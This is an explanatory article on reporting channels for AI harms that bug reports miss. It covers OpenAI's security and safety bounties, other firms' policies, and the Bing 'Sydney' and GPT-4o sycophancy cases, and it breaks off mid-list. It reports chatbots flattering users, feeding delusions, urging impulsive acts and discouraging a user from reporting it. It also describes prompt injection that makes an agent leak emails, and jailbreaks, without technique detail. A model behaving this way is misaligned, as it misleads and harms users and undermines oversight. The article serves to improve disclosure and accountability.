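# Feedback channels for AI harms and unexpected behaviour that bug reports do not cover

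## What a bug report assumes and where AI failures fall outside it

Software companies have long relied on outsiders to report faults, usually through bug reports. A bug report states how the software departs from its specification and gives steps to reproduce the fault. Chatbots and other AI systems have bugs of this sort, and companies can handle those with existing procedures. But AI systems also fail in ways that fit a bug report poorly. For example, a chatbot may flatter its user, reinforce a delusion, or seem to get worse one week in a way nobody can reproduce on demand. People who notice such problems need a broad feedback channel, meaning any route for reporting harm or odd behaviour without first fitting it into a bug or vulnerability category.

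### The path of an ordinary report

Security reports follow the most formal version of the path. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, by reading or altering data without permission or by stopping the system from working. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that brokers such reports between finders and vendors, divides the work into six phases in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. Someone discovers the weakness and reports it to the vendor. An analyst checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against others, developers prepare a remedy, the parties tell the public, and whoever runs the software installs the remedy. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder tells the responsible organisation first and the public later, after time for a fix, because announcing a weakness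 before a remedy exists can give attackers an advantage until one is available.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published recent official advice on running such a programme, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), with the National Security Agency and cybersecurity centres in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The agencies want vendors to state the minimum a report should contain, such as a summary or a proof of concept (a small demonstration that the weakness is real). The vendor should reply within a set time, such as two or three business days, and then triage the report, sorting it by validity, severity and who must act. After the fix, the weakness gets a public record with a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard catalogue of known software weaknesses. The agencies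 also recommend a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who test a system in good faith, or action against their accounts. The agencies' sample wording covers only the legal part. Some companies add a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports that meet published rules of scope.

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) point out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that when US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the national database", which admits only entries with a CVE number. A fault that cannot get a number can therefore easily end up with no one responsible for fixing it.

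### Five assumptions, and a complaint that breaks them

A bug report assumes that somebody has written down the right behaviour, that other people can reproduce the fault, that the fault has a location, that a discrete change would remove it, and that one party owns the thing that has to change.

In a hypothetical case, Daniel asks a chatbot whether he should put his savings into a café. The chatbot calls the plan brave and well thought out. He pushes back a little, half hoping it will object, but it gives him more reasons to go ahead. He returns most evenings for a month, and by the end he has stopped asking his sister, who had doubts. Eventually he decides that the chatbot agrees too readily and sits down to file a bug report.

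In the form's first box, for expected behaviour, Daniel writes "honest advice". No specification defines how much encouragement is too much, and the company may well want its assistant to be both candid and supportive. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, a proposal to adapt coordinated disclosure to machine learning, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) observe that a model's decision can violate one of its stated intents while satisfying another. Their real-world example is the software Facebook uses to police hate speech and harassment, whose rules are so intricate that an outsider can hardly distinguish a breach from an understandable mistake. A report that looks damning may reveal no flaw, and the company may reject a valid one on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot verify.

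It is also unclear whether a single bad answer is a fault. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use, whereas a report of an easy way round the filter is worth having. Yet Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that some outputs are unacceptable even once. A form cannot settle where a given failure falls between these extremes, so someone has to judge each case.

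Next, Daniel has to give the steps to reproduce the problem, so he pastes in his question. A chatbot usually picks each word, or part of a word, at random from the likely candidates, so an engineer who tries the same question may get a sober list of reasons why cafés close. Suppose the current model over-praises in 30 per cent of such conversations and last month's version did so in 20 per cent. A single transcript is consistent with either rate. To tell the two versions apart by the usual statistical standards (5 per cent significance, 80 per cent power), the engineer would need roughly 300 conversations with each.

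Even 300 conversations would miss part of the complaint, since Daniel's trouble built up over a month of evenings and each answer might look fine on its own. Other harms become visible only when different people's results are compared. Cattell and colleagues imagine a model that an independent auditor verifies as free of demographic bias, but that later proves biased against a group the auditor never examined. A member of that group could hardly have shown this from her own results alone. Users of hosted models also see no version number, and once the company has changed the model, nobody outside the company can reproduce the old behaviour.

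Daniel has nothing to write in the box for component and version. A typical security notice names a product and a range of releases, such as "versions 3.2.9 and earlier". Spring and colleagues stress that this system works for ordinary programming errors in machine-learning software, such as memory mistakes in the TensorFlow library. But Daniel's complaint concerns what the model learned in training. That depends on an enormous number of numerical weights acting together, so no engineer can open a file and find the line that makes the chatbot agree.

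A fault in an AI model also can't be removed by deleting a line of code. In security, as Spring and colleagues explain, a fix usually means patching out the vulnerable code or retiring the system, and anything that only reduces the impact is a mitigation. For a model, the remedy may be to retrain it, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. Retraining can change behaviour that nobody complained about. For example, a model that has learned to disagree more may start disagreeing with people who are right. The old fault can also return in a later version, so Cattell and colleagues want companies to keep the evidence from every accepted report and rerun it periodically. A company in a hurry could instead add a line to the chatbot's standing instructions telling it to be frank, which security staff would recognise as a mitigation.

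Finally, a bug report assumes a single, identifiable vendor. Suppose Daniel met the chatbot inside a budgeting app whose maker rents the model from a larger company. It is not obvious which of the two he should write to. A flaw in one model can recur in dozens of products, but people who report flaws often tell only one vendor, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute, says that such reporters are "not looking across all the vendors and third-party integrators". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a shared reporting form, adds that some flaws affect many companies' models at once. Companies do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so the finder has to notify each one.

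Ordinary software breaks some of these assumptions too. CERT/CC's guide warns vendors that some reports will be difficult or impossible to reproduce. It also includes a role for a coordinator who brings several companies together, because vendors assemble many products from other firms' components. When a weakness lies in a shared protocol that nobody can use safely, the CVE rules assign one number to the protocol itself, which makes its designer responsible for the repair. Security practice therefore has at least partial answers for faults that are hard to reproduce or have several owners, but it offers much less help in deciding what the right behaviour was. Even a sample of conversations large enough to establish how often the chatbot praises a bad plan would not establish how often it should.

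CISA and its partners recommend that vendors keep vulnerability reports apart from customer support, where they may be overlooked or undervalued. This is sensible for security, but it leaves complaints that fail the security test, such as Daniel's, in customer support, where they face the same risk.

### Vulnerability, flaw, incident and hazard

Daniel's complaint is about a flaw, which is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone exploits it. It is not about a vulnerability in the sense above, since nobody exploited anything. If he loses his savings because the chatbot encouraged him, that is an incident, an event in which an AI system has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Here it would be the combination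 of a model that agrees readily and people who consult only that model about large decisions.

The literature uses these terms less consistently. Longpre and colleagues define hazard and vulnerability in the same words, noting only that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second. Cattell and colleagues use the narrow definition of vulnerability from MITRE, the organisation that manages CVE. The CVE programme's own rules, which Spring and colleagues quote, are looser. They disclaim any strict definition and count something as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one. Under that rule, a company could in principle classify excessive agreement as a vulnerability, but it is not required to.

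"Flaw" has two published definitions, which cover different things. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. They judge this against the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, limits and known problems. A reporter can then point to something specific, such as a promised false-positive rate of 0.001. The drawback is that the developer writes the model card. In one of the paper's sample scope statements, a language model has no protections and prompt injections (text that smuggles in instructions to hijack the model) are out of scope. A developer who listed "may be too agreeable" among the known issues would arguably have ruled out Daniel's case in advance. The proposal tries to limit this power with a clause that brings widespread uses into scope even if the developer never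 planned for them, and with an independent panel to hear appeals.

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy related to safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. This is nearly CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, with "security policy" widened. Because the policy can be implicit, a behaviour can count even if the developer foresaw and tolerated it, or if it has not yet hurt anybody. Daniel's report would qualify without his having to find a sentence in a model card that the behaviour violates. But almost anyone with a grievance could qualify too, because no document sets out the implicit policy and whoever receives the report has to decide what it is. The older definition, which refers to the design's intent, is broader in one respect. It would cover a chatbot that suddenly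 began answering in Latin, though that might breach no policy on safety or anything like it. For a channel meant to catch what nobody planned for, the definition that includes implicit policies seems better, provided that someone has time to read the reports.

### Open reporting in aviation

Aviation has run a channel of this open kind since 1976. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator,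 set up a reporting programme in 1975 and then had NASA receive and process the reports, so that people could report without exposing themselves to the agency that enforces the rules.

The result is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone may report an actual or potential deficiency in aviation safety. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern crimes or accidents. It also waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report their own violation to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was their first in five years. The FAA may still record a finding of violation. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and group reports about the same event. The staff are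 retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots, and NASA does not let them keep jobs with the FAA or an airline. They remove names and alert whoever can act, but they do not verify the reports and have no power to correct problems themselves. The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month.

One alert in the NASA briefing concerned taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but undertook to repaint the "X" on the pavement, enlarge it and move it closer to the runway edge, because pilots might struggle to see it in bad weather. This would have failed as a bug report because nothing departed from the specification. The parallel with chatbots is limited, because Daniel lacks the training and incentive that many people who report to NASA have. Most of them work in aviation and know what a normal flight looks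 like, and pilots can protect their licences by filing within ten days.

### The routes such reports take

AI has no single equivalent of the NASA system. Longpre and colleagues, who compared 12 places to report AI flaws and incidents, call the arrangements fragmented, and many complaints never reach a dedicated reporting system anyway. The routes differ mostly in how much they let a person explain:

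- Forms have boxes for what happened and which product was involved.
- Ratings are thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on single answers. Companies usually read them as totals, so the reason behind any one click is lost.
- Support inboxes take complaints in ordinary prose, in among the billing questions.
- On public forums users compare notes with one another, whether or not anyone from the company is reading.
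- Staff who try a model form impressions of it, sometimes no more definite than a sense that something is off.
- Contests reward outsiders for finding harms, including biases that a security bounty would turn away.
- Public authorities receive complaints from people who cannot get an answer from the company, or who never thought of asking it.

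## How OpenAI separates bug bounties from model behaviour reports

OpenAI uses several of these routes and has published rules for which reports go to each. It pays outsiders for reports of security vulnerabilities and, since March 2026, of some safety problems that are not vulnerabilities. It sends most other complaints about how its models behave to a web form and pays nothing for them. OpenAI has moved this boundary once, but it still decides which reports go unpaid largely by the reasoning it gave in 2023.

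### What the 2023 bounty left out

OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023 on Bugcrowd, which hosts such programmes for companies. Fortune (2023) reported a maximum reward of $20,000. Bugcrowd already listed 14 vulnerabilities with an average payout of $1,287.50, though most rewards fell between $200 and $300.

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, OpenAI asked researchers to keep model safety issues out of the programme and report them through a separate form, because investigating them takes a great deal of specialist research. In the programme's rules on Bugcrowd, OpenAI explains that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Ordinary bug reporting relies on the assumption that a discrete change will remove the fault. OpenAI accepts that this assumption doesn't hold for its models and concludes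 that reports of model safety issues should go elsewhere.

The rules exclude jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety restrictions, as well as getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things, or write malicious code. They also exclude hallucinations. The word usually means confident false statements, but OpenAI's examples are narrower, such as a model pretending to reveal secrets or to be a computer running code. The company was probably trying to deter mistaken security reports in which someone asks ChatGPT for a password, gets an invented one and claims a reward. A problem with a model's answers can still qualify if it has a further security impact that OpenAI can verify directly, such as exposing another customer's data.

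OpenAI did extend its safe harbour to research on model issues, provided researchers followed the programme's rules, which include using only their own accounts, stopping if they come across other people's data, and making no threats. Researchers need this protection because testing for harmful outputs often breaches a company's terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, warn that safe harbour may not clearly apply to jailbreaks when a company excludes them from its security channel. OpenAI's wording removes at least some of that doubt. The company may also "in some very limited cases" reward academic research on model safety submitted as papers.

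The larger difference is in what OpenAI promises to do with a report. Someone who reports a vulnerability can expect a prompt first response, help with validation, and a detailed explanation if OpenAI lowers the report's priority. The first person to report a unique vulnerability also gets credit if it leads to a change in code or configuration. In the same rules, OpenAI promises only that researchers can use reports about model behaviour to improve the model.

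### The unpaid form and the missing reply

A related form for feedback on chat models suggests how OpenAI treats such submissions. OpenAI uses it to request examples where the models "did not meet your expectations", and people who submit it agree that OpenAI may use the data for training and evaluations (prepared tests that a developer runs on a model). Daniel, the café saver from the previous section, could easily respond, because he would not have to name a component or prove that the chatbot had departed from a specification. But he would be supplying research data, and nothing in the request implies that anyone would tell him what became of it.

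Some users found this frustrating. In *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user complains that people who send a comprehensive report through the model behaviour form will probably hear nothing back. The user suggests that reviewers mark each report as a duplicate, inadequate, inaccurate, about a third party, or resolved, and that the system pass this label on automatically. Another user would have liked "some kind of acknowledgement". In a reply more sympathetic to OpenAI, a user argues that many of these problems call for research, because a model may produce an output that is hard to reproduce, and reweighting the model can have side effects.

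The thread contains only a handful of opinions, so it isn't evidence of how often OpenAI replies. Still, the proposal seems sensible. If reviewers already read every report, they must form some view of it, and sending that view to the reporter would take little extra work. But the list has no label for a valid report that nobody yet knows how to act on. The sympathetic reply suggests that many reports about model behaviour would need that label.

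Users also had trouble finding the right place to report. In *Just trying to help report errors*, Toddd described an image request that OpenAI's system had apparently blocked by mistake. A reply, seemingly from OpenAI staff, said to send such reports to the support chat in the company's Help Center and conceded that the process was "more confusing than it should be". Elsewhere in its help pages, OpenAI tells people to report a conversation with a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT) through a menu inside the product. Users with a complaint about a model's behaviour therefore have to choose between forms, a menu and customer support, with little way of knowing which one reaches the people who train the model.

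### No CVE number for behaviour

OpenAI may assign CVE numbers, the public catalogue identifiers for known vulnerabilities, to faults in its own products. *OpenAI CVE assignment policy* (OpenAI, 2025) limits them to technical security vulnerabilities and excludes model behaviour and content, including jailbreaks and hallucinations. It encourages people to report those through "dedicated channels", which it does not name. For vulnerabilities, the company aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, share noteworthy progress, and agree a timetable for disclosure once a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place.

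Many security faults in ChatGPT would not get a number either, because OpenAI generally assigns numbers only for faults in software it distributes, and ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own servers. The missing number therefore does not by itself show that the company takes model behaviour less seriously. But without one, outsiders cannot look up which behaviour problems people have reported or whether OpenAI has dealt with them, so the earlier worry about faults that nobody counts as "known" applies fully here.

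### The Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026

On 25 March 2026, in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI (2026) announced a second public bounty for "meaningful abuse and safety risks" that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It lists three categories:

- **Agentic risks** concern agents, AI systems that act for a user by browsing websites or sending messages, for example. The main case is prompt injection by a third party, where an attacker's text hijacks someone's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The category also covers an agent that performs a disallowed action on OpenAI's website at scale, and other potentially harmful actions if the report indicates plausible and material harm.
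- **Proprietary information** covers model outputs that reveal confidential information related to reasoning, as well as other leaks of OpenAI's secrets.
- **Account and platform integrity** covers ways to get round controls on automation, manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account, or evade a ban.

The last two categories mainly protect OpenAI. The first does more for users and includes risks from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Quinn describes in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* as a way for agents to connect to email, databases and file storage.

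To qualify, a hijacking must work at least 50 per cent of the time. This relaxes the usual demand for reproducibility, but the threshold is a crude guide to harm. An attack that works 40 per cent of the time would not qualify, yet it would hijack about 400 of every thousand agents that visited the attacker's page. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't specify the number of attempts. A researcher who tries an attack ten times has about a one in six chance of seeing fewer than five successes, even if the attack's true success rate is 60 per cent.

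Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme. The programme also excludes general ways round the content policy unless they have a demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI's examples of excluded cases are a model using rude language or returning information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. The company periodically runs private bounty campaigns for some kinds of more dangerous content, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and researchers can apply to join them.

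Under a new clause, OpenAI may also consider rewarding flaws that fit none of the categories, case by case, if they facilitate "direct paths to user harm and actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI had used the word "discrete" in the 2023 exclusion to explain why model safety issues as a class did not belong in a bounty. The new clause widens eligibility by letting a reporter try to show that an individual problem has a discrete remedy, although OpenAI still prefers problems that engineers can repair one at a time. Quinn takes the clause to require clear guidance on the fix, which would put the burden on the reporter, but OpenAI's wording is less definite about who must supply that guidance.

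The safety and security teams triage submissions together and may reroute a report from one bounty to the other, so a researcher who picks the wrong one does not have to start again. The announcement does not mention rerouting reports between either bounty and the model behaviour form.

The top safety reward is $7,500, which SecurityWeek reports is for consistently reproducible issues of high severity. OpenAI had already raised its maximum security reward from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. Average payments were much closer. Quinn found that, a few days after launch, the safety programme had rewarded two reports at an average of $500, while security payouts over the previous three months averaged $590.95. Two reports are too few to show what the safety programme will pay in the long run.

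Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI's base reward for an exceptional critical security finding is still up to $100,000, but that bonuses can now bring the total to $172,000. One bonus rewards high-quality reports, and OpenAI stresses the value of a reliable proof of concept that isolates the bug and shows when someone can exploit it. If the safety maximum is still $7,500, the top security reward is now about 23 times the top safety reward.

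### Four reports under the rules

Four hypothetical reports show how the rules work in practice.

Priya, a security researcher, hides instructions in a web page. When a ChatGPT agent visits the page from her test account, it sends the account's private emails to an address she controls. If the attack works in at least half of her attempts, it fits the first category of the Safety Bug Bounty. If the flaw instead lets her open files she isn't authorised to open, OpenAI wants it reported to the Security Bug Bounty. Either way, a team triages her report, and she may get paid.

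Suppose Tom asks ChatGPT to play a drunken sailor and it insults him. Both bounties exclude almost exactly this case, which seems reasonable, since his request invited the insult. It would be stranger if ChatGPT insulted someone who had asked for a soup recipe, and staff might want to know about that because it could be an early sign that something had gone wrong in training. But it would still be a problem with the content of an answer, with no obvious security impact or material harm, so it would go to the same unpaid form as Tom's report.

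Daniel's report that the chatbot flattered him about his café for a month does not describe a security vulnerability or fit any of the three safety categories. The case-by-case clause is unlikely to help him, so he is left with the form. Any harm would come through his own decision to spend his savings, so OpenAI could easily call it indirect. He also cannot identify a discrete remedy. If the flattery had arrived with a particular update, restoring the previous version might count as one, but Daniel cannot see which version he was using or what had changed. Even OpenAI, in its early assessment of a flattering update to GPT-4o, thought that several changes, each apparently beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

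Maria's brother has talked to ChatGPT every night for six weeks and now believes he has discovered a law of physics that governments want to suppress. He has stopped going to work. The path to harm is arguably direct, because the chatbot has repeatedly encouraged the belief. But Maria cannot propose a discrete fix, and nobody can rerun the six weeks of conversations to see whether the same thing happens in half the attempts. The evidence is in her brother's account, and the safety programme follows the security programme's rules, which tell researchers to interact only with their own accounts unless OpenAI authorises otherwise. Her report also belongs with the unpaid form.

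Maria's case is far more serious than Tom's, yet both reports take the same route. The bounties sort reports by whether someone can demonstrate and fix the fault, which is a poor measure of how badly a person has been hurt. Maria probably won't mind missing a reward, but the rules also don't commit OpenAI to giving her the prompt response and severity assessment that Priya can expect, which matters more.

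### Policies at other companies

Most AI companies have less elaborate rules than OpenAI, according to Piao, Li and Woods's *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). They studied 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from lists kept by the market research firm Gartner. They checked each for a published policy, a bounty or at least a security contact, and followed changes up to August 2025, before OpenAI launched its safety programme. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36 per cent). Only 48 (18 per cent) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

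Piao and colleagues then counted how often those policies accepted or refused particular problems. A selection of the counts shows where companies disagree:

| Problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
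| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small because few policies go into this much detail, but companies largely agree on problems that breach a familiar security goal or threaten their intellectual property, and much less on the content of a model's answers. The study places OpenAI in a group of eight "back channel" companies, which send AI issues to an unpaid route outside the bounty. The Safety Bug Bounty has since made that description partly out of date, but it still fits Daniel's and Maria's reports.

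The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of the companies accepted such problems as vulnerability reports. However, the database relies heavily on media coverage, so it probably contains too many newsworthy failures and too few quiet security breaches. Companies may also act on problems that their policies leave out. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy did not mention AI.

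Piao and colleagues count Google among the nine companies that most actively support AI reports. Google runs a separate reward programme for abuse risks, on the grounds that these are often inherent to a product's features. But it rejects jailbreaks, partly because they affect only the user's own session. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google relies on feedback tools inside its products for these problems. A user can click thumbs-down and choose a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", or file a legal complaint. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the thumbs-down route, they got no acknowledgement and found no way to track whether anyone would act. They also found that both tools deal with particular answers and give users no way to describe the method that produced them.

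Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does pay for some jailbreaks. Quinn reports that in 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic also has a bounty for outputs related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers accepted into that programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and may not discuss their findings outside it without express consent, even after Anthropic has resolved them. OpenAI's private bounty for this type of harm has a similar agreement.

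In 2026 Anthropic set up a different arrangement for its Fable 5 model, limited to jailbreaks that elicit help with cyberattacks. Anyone may submit one without signing an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Researchers can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected companies about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities within days of its launch. The arrangement shows that a company can accept reports about a model's outputs from the general public without paying for them or requiring indefinite secrecy.

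These programmes may not help Daniel or Maria, since nobody in their stories circumvented a safeguard. Piao and colleagues quote a broader statement in which Anthropic invites "any reports on model safety concerns" in Claude, which could cover a model that flatters users or feeds their delusions. Such a broad invitation is useful to someone like Maria if staff assess the reports.

### Reasons for the narrow scope

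In 2023, OpenAI said it excluded these problems because nobody can fix them directly. When Piao and colleagues tallied companies' reasons for excluding AI problems, only two companies said a patch was impossible. Eight cited too little demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five cited a lack of reproducibility, and four accepted the risk as low. Amazon, for example, argued that some of these issues have no clear security impact for it to verify, and Meta excluded those that "cannot consistently be reproduced".

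The volume of reports probably matters too, although it does not appear in that tally. Almost anyone can get a chatbot to write something foolish, whereas breaking into a company's database takes skill. If OpenAI paid even $200 for each example of foolish output, it would soon receive more than its staff could read, and serious security reports might get lost among them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject the claim that jailbreaks take long-term effort to fix, citing methods that let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also object that companies grade reports themselves, often against unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to understate the severity. They want companies to publish those criteria, allow appeals to an independent expert, and keep reporting routes open all year. Both work with people who look for such flaws (Gleave runs FAR.AI,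 a non-profit that tests models for developers), so they have experience with bad reporting channels and an interest in improving them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

They suspect that fear of lawsuits may also play a part, since a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that it explains any particular company's silence. An overloaded or badly organised safety team would produce the same silence.

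Their case is strong for jailbreaks of this kind, because an expert can check whether the instructions would work and a developer can train a filter to recognise similar requests. It is much weaker for flattery. A filter for flattery would also block deserved praise, and a bounty would give people a reason to coax a chatbot into flattering them and then report it. OpenAI is probably right not to pay Daniel for each transcript, but that doesn't justify failing to acknowledge his report or treating it as less urgent than a leaked file. NASA's analysts screen every aviation report, including those about problems they can't fix.

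## Early warnings missed at Bing Chat and GPT-4o

Companies have sometimes released a chatbot after somebody had noticed what was wrong with it. About eleven weeks before Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, a user complained about a hostile chatbot on a Microsoft forum, but the complaint went to a support agent who did not recognise the product. In April 2025, staff at OpenAI thought that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, felt wrong. The decision-makers knew of these doubts but gave them too little weight, and launched the update because test users liked it.

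### A forum post about "Sidney"

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude new chat mode in Bing. The forum no longer exists, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), the chatbot "became rude" after the user, Deepa Gupta, compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot replied that this was useless and that "no one will listen to you or believe you". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, though they resemble what other people encountered three months later.

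A second user on the forum wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely, as Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*. The customer service agent who answered wasn't sure she understood the post and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?"

Gupta's post had most of what a report to a broad feedback channel should include. It described the behaviour in ordinary prose and quoted the chatbot's replies at length. But Microsoft was testing the chatbot unannounced, and the agent apparently did not know it existed, so she could hardly have known which team to tell.

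Microsoft (2023) launched the new Bing on 7 February as a limited preview. Within days, users were publishing hostile conversations with it. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that it wanted to escape the search engine. Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to the November thread only after these conversations appeared. Marcus, a scientist and critic of current AI, first suspected a hoax, then publicised the thread in his newsletter.

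Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, had just tweeted that nobody had made this kind of complaint in the year that Sydney had been running in several markets. According to Matsakis, he later conceded that his team's analysis seemed to have overlooked a few. A reader's comment on a post by Marcus quotes Parakhin as calling the problem a genuine surprise and saying the team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI). If so, an insulting chatbot may not have fit any of the categories the team was checking. His first tweet also shows how easily a company can mistake a lack of complaints in its own records for evidence that users are satisfied.

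Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing, but said that the Indian tests, which began in late 2020, used "earlier models". It might therefore argue that Gupta had used a different product. But Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4, the model behind the public version, through Bing in India in 2022, without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. This makes it more likely that Gupta used something close to the launched product, but it doesn't establish which model wrote those replies.

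Matsakis can forgive executives for not reading a few forum posts, but she thinks they should have expected trouble because Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist and sexist messages. OpenAI had also urged Microsoft to slow the integration of its technology into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that TheWrap summarises in *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. One forum post would be weak evidence by itself, but given that history, it deserved a reply from someone who knew what Sydney was.

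### The first week and the limit on chats

In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft reported that after seven days of public testing, 71 per cent of testers had given a thumbs-up to the AI-powered answers that Bing wrote in response to searches. The post gave no approval rate for chat, so the figure could not have revealed a fault in long conversations, though people often read it as a rating of the chatbot.

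The same post did acknowledge that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone Microsoft had not intended. The company thought that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It told readers that this took a lot of prompting, "so most of you won't run into it".

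Under a separate heading, Microsoft listed slow loading, broken links and incorrect formatting. These were ordinary bugs, and the company had already fixed many of them in its daily releases. It had no comparable fix for the chatbot's tone, so it limited users' exposure by capping chats at five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn is one question and one reply. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* dates the cap to 17 February.

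Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* reports that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of chats had 50 or more messages. Trouble began at 15 questions, so the share of chats long enough to go wrong was at least 1 per cent and probably larger. Five days later, *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* (2023) reported that Microsoft had admitted more than a million people to the preview. If each person had held one chat, 1 per cent would be 10,000 chats. The announcement also repeated the 71 per cent figure, again for search and answers, and did not mention the hostile conversations.

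The cap mitigated the problem by stopping users from reaching a twentieth turn, without changing how the model would behave there. It also cut off harmless long chats, and users objected. Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day and promised further improvements to the model, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. It later allowed 15 per session and 150 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.

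Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, making a similar case for public testing. They have a point, because few people in a laboratory would argue with a search engine for two hours. But Gupta, a member of the public, had found the problem in a chatbot Microsoft had released to the public, and had written to the company about it. Public testing teaches a company very little if users' reports don't reach the people running the test.

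### Four checks on GPT-4o

OpenAI had a much more formal process, and it explained unusually frankly how that process failed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Before the launch, OpenAI had put the update through four kinds of check:

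- **Offline evaluations** are prepared tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
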